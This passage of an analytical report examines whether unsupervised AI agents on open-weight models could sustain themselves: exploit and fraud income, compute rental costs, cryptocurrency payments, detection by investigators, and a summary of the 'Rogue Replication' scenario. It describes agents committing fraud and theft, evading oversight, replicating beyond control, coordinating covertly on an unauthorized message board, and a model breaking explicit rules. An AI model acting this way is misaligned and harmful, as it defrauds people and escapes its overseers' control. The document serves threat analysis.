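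Firefox also shows the limits of that reply. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used them to compromise all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, months after Mozilla's burst of repairs. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although preparing the experiments cost more than $100,000. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same total spending. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

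A better model also helps only defenders who can act on what it finds. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. But it quotes Papadatos, an opponent of releasing dangerous models, who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. The reply is therefore convincing for companies like Google and Mozilla, which update their browsers every week, but much less convincing for organizations that take months to install an update.

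But human criminals can download GLM-5.3 too, so a rogue agent adds to the danger only if it attacks something no person would have attacked, or continues past the point where the police would have arrested a person.

### Many copies

A hundred thousand weak agents might do what one can't, because they can divide up a task, work around the clock and share what each one learns. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face coordinated through an unauthorized message board. But they were OpenAI's own models, so the incident is weak evidence about what less capable agents could do together.

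How much extra copies help depends on the task. Ten times as many agents can send ten times as many fraudulent messages or check ten times as many servers for a known flaw. Extra copies help far less if none of them has the ability a task requires. In another of Anthropic's tests that Kumari reports, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Better weights might have achieved more on those tasks than a thousand more copies of GLM-5.2.

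Growth also makes the agents easier to find, because each new installation adds a host, a stream of payments and perhaps some victims, any of which can lead investigators to the others. A population large enough to matter has to earn its rent by competing with supervised agents, which run the same open-weight models or better ones on far more chips.

Neither disadvantage would wipe out a population of agents that supports itself through crime. Supervised agents mostly don't compete for criminal income, and exposure harms the population only if somebody acts on it.

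### Waiting for better weights

An agent that survives can become more capable over time. When a developer releases the weights of a better model, the agent can download them, keep its notes and instructions, and continue on the new model. It would stay a few months behind the frontier without doing any research. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, twelve days after it began selling access to the model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test that Moonshot ran itself.

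The agent might need more hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters. These take up 1,400 GB even at 4 bits each, which is more than the sixteen H100s in two machines can hold, so the agent would have to rent a third machine and pay 50% more. The best open-weight models have been getting larger even as small models improve.

Whether a waiting agent can get better weights also depends on developers' decisions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, although this only lowered its score on one set of problems from 90.5 to 81 percent. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese developers to fall further behind because they have lost access to rented chips and because US companies are making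 it harder to train on their models' outputs. If developers stopped releasing their best models, the agent would have to steal weights or use those already public, which, as AISI points out, nobody can withdraw.

An agent that waits for a better model may have little advantage over a new one. Anyone who wants a rogue agent to run on Kimi K3.1 Pro could start one on the day the model is released. An agent that had already survived for two years would have a head start only in savings, accounts and a reputation with hosts as a reliable customer. Permissionless money helps with the savings, because the agent can keep them for years without trusting a person to hold them.

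It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the same goals. They might be partly in its written instructions, which it can copy, and partly in the old weights, which it would leave behind. A new model might follow the instructions, reinterpret them or refuse them. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit rule when doing so led to the correct answer, so it might not reliably follow the instructions it is given.

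### A thousand installations

A population of 1,000 installations with sixteen H100s each would use 16,000 chips. That is about 0.08 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's total. At the $40 an hour per installation used above, rent would be $29.2 million a month, or about $350 million a year. With 150 agents per installation, the population would have 150,000 agents on a model like R1.

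Together, these agents would work as many hours a month as about 680,000 full-time workers, though without the same range of skills. Each would have to bring in $195 a month to cover its share of the rent. Fraud could provide that if each agent cheated one person a month out of $200, for a total of 150,000 victims a month.

Exploits would be a less dependable source of income, because the population would run out of targets before it ran out of chips. At the $1,000 that Ament and colleagues paid per Firefox version, one day's rent would pay for about 960 attacks, but only a few programs are as widely used as Firefox. The search for new smart contract flaws described earlier cost only about as much as five minutes' rent. To cover its rent with large thefts, the population would need one the size of the $120 million Balancer theft every four months.

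The population could also improve its own model by refining what others released, but it could hardly catch up with them. The reinforcement learning that produced R1 would take about nine hours on 16,000 chips in one place, and perhaps a few days if the chips were scattered. Repeating Grok 4's training would take about two and a half years even with all the chips in one building. OpenAI had more than a hundred times as many chips at the end of 2025.

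Few of the hosts would notice anything odd. Each would see a customer with two machines and a bill of about $29,000 a month, which is typical of a small AI company. But the population would need 16,000 chips, more than twice as many as Akash and io.net together seem to have active, so it would have to rent most of them from ordinary companies, some of which check their customers.

The payments would be easier to notice. One month's rent would be nearly twice the $15 million that, by Visa's adjusted count, x402 had carried since its launch. Exchanges would see hosting companies cash out large sums from unfamiliar customers, and police would receive complaints from thousands of victims. Linking the payments and complaints to a single population would take longer, especially if the installations used different wallets and committed different crimes.

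The population could survive some losses. If each new installation again costs a month's rent to set up, a margin of 5 percent would pay to replace the 50 installations lost when investigators close 5 percent each month. If they closed half each month, the population would need a margin of 50 percent, which is hard to sustain even in crime.

### If each chip could do ten times as much

Suppose a new open-weight model let the same 150,000 agents do the same work on a tenth of the hardware. They would need 1,600 H100s, costing $2.9 million a month. Even the lowest estimate of active devices on io.net is higher than 1,600, though many of those devices are weaker than an H100. Agents that had needed hundreds of ordinary hosting companies might then run mostly on token markets and a few careless hosts.

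An unsupervised agent that needed only a tenth of the chips would not necessarily be richer. Its supervised competitors would also need a tenth of the chips, so the price of honest work would fall along with the agent's rent for chips. Income from theft wouldn't fall in the same way, although defenders could also search for flaws more cheaply.

The population could instead keep all 16,000 chips and run 1.5 million agents, or run a more capable model. The effect of a more capable model is the hardest to assess, because a small gain in ability can make a new kind of attack possible, as the change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 did in Anthropic's test.

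If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. Qwen 3.5 Flash came out nine months after R1 with a nineteenth of the parameters, which suggests that the gain can come faster. Any plan that relies on weak agents being too expensive to run in large numbers may therefore need revising within a year or two.

### The Rogue Replication scenario

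In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, Ånestrand (2025) imagines how such a population might develop. The scenario is a variant of *AI 2027*, a widely read fictional forecast of AI development. It is useful for following the arguments through, but it is not evidence that any of this will happen.

In the story, the first wave starts in mid-2026, when a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send out agents with instructions and starting funds, such as cryptocurrency. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026. Seventy percent try to make money, 20 percent wage cyberwarfare for governments, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals and 3 percent want to cause destruction. They can fine-tune themselves and improve their tools, but they lack the computing power to do much more.

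In the scenario, the agents then benefit from waiting. In early 2027 a stronger model, Agent-2, leaks from its developer. Copies of it soon replace most of the existing agents, and the population reaches about a million. One leak begins when a cloud provider notices several accounts making large purchases with cryptocurrency. Somebody there realizes that the customer may be an AI, copies its weights and sells access to them instead of reporting it. The AI isn't stopped because the person who noticed it has more to gain by keeping quiet.

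In Ånestrand's scenario, governments require strict identity checks for cloud customers, but many weak agents get past them by hacking, stealing identities or paying people to help. These agents don't take over the world. They matter to the story mainly because of the damage they do and because the constant crises push governments to cooperate. The most dangerous escape comes in October 2027, when a far more capable system called Agent-4 breaks out of the leading developer.

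The scenario's dates were too early, at least on the public record, since none of the 2026 incidents described above involved a large population of agents that covered its own costs. The scenario also depends on the agents earning enough to grow exponentially within months, and the results from the real shops and the search for smart contract flaws give little reason to expect that. Its account of motives is more plausible, because most of its rogue agents are started by a person who wants money and gives them some starting funds.

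### Without cryptocurrency

A single weak agent would lose little if cryptocurrency had never existed, provided that agents could still find human accomplices and commit ordinary payment fraud. Somebody who wanted to release one could use a credit card to pay for its hosting, and one sympathetic person could cover the costs of an agent that needs $34 a month. The agent could also use stolen cards or exposed API keys.

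Without cryptocurrency, the agent's savings would be less secure. With no bank account of its own, it would have to keep its money in someone else's name. That person could spend it, a bank could freeze it and a court could seize it. The agent would also depend on that person to keep paying the rent, whereas a self-custodial wallet would let it pay an accomplice a little at a time and replace him if he became unreliable.

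This would be a serious problem for the population of 1,000 installations. If each accomplice could move $100,000 a month without attracting attention, the population would need about 290 of them to pay its rent. Each would have bank records in their own name, and any of them could take the money or talk to the police. Some criminal organizations manage people and bank accounts on this scale, but they can threaten or befriend their members in person.

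Without cryptocurrency, agents would also have less to steal. There would be no smart contracts to rob, no coins to mine on someone else's GPUs and no meme tokens to promote. Agents could still demand ransoms and run scams, but banks could block or reverse some of the payments. Without the chance of a theft like the one from Balancer, few weak agents would have enough money for access to computing power, rather than its cost, to become their main problem. Cryptocurrency may therefore help agents at least as much by giving them something to steal as by giving them a way to pay for computing power.

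Without cryptocurrency, Akash and io.net would not exist in their present form, and an agent would lose access to several thousand GPUs whose owners may not ask who it is. It could still use small hosting companies with lax checks and rental sites for private GPUs. Some of these machines would be cheaper because Pearl's miners would not be bidding for them.

Cryptocurrency makes much less difference for agents with capable human partners. Chinese buyers obtained tens of thousands of restricted chips through companies and intermediaries. A company that wanted to run an unsupervised agent could pay for its machines by bank transfer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had the same hardware without cryptocurrency, since OpenAI was paying for it.
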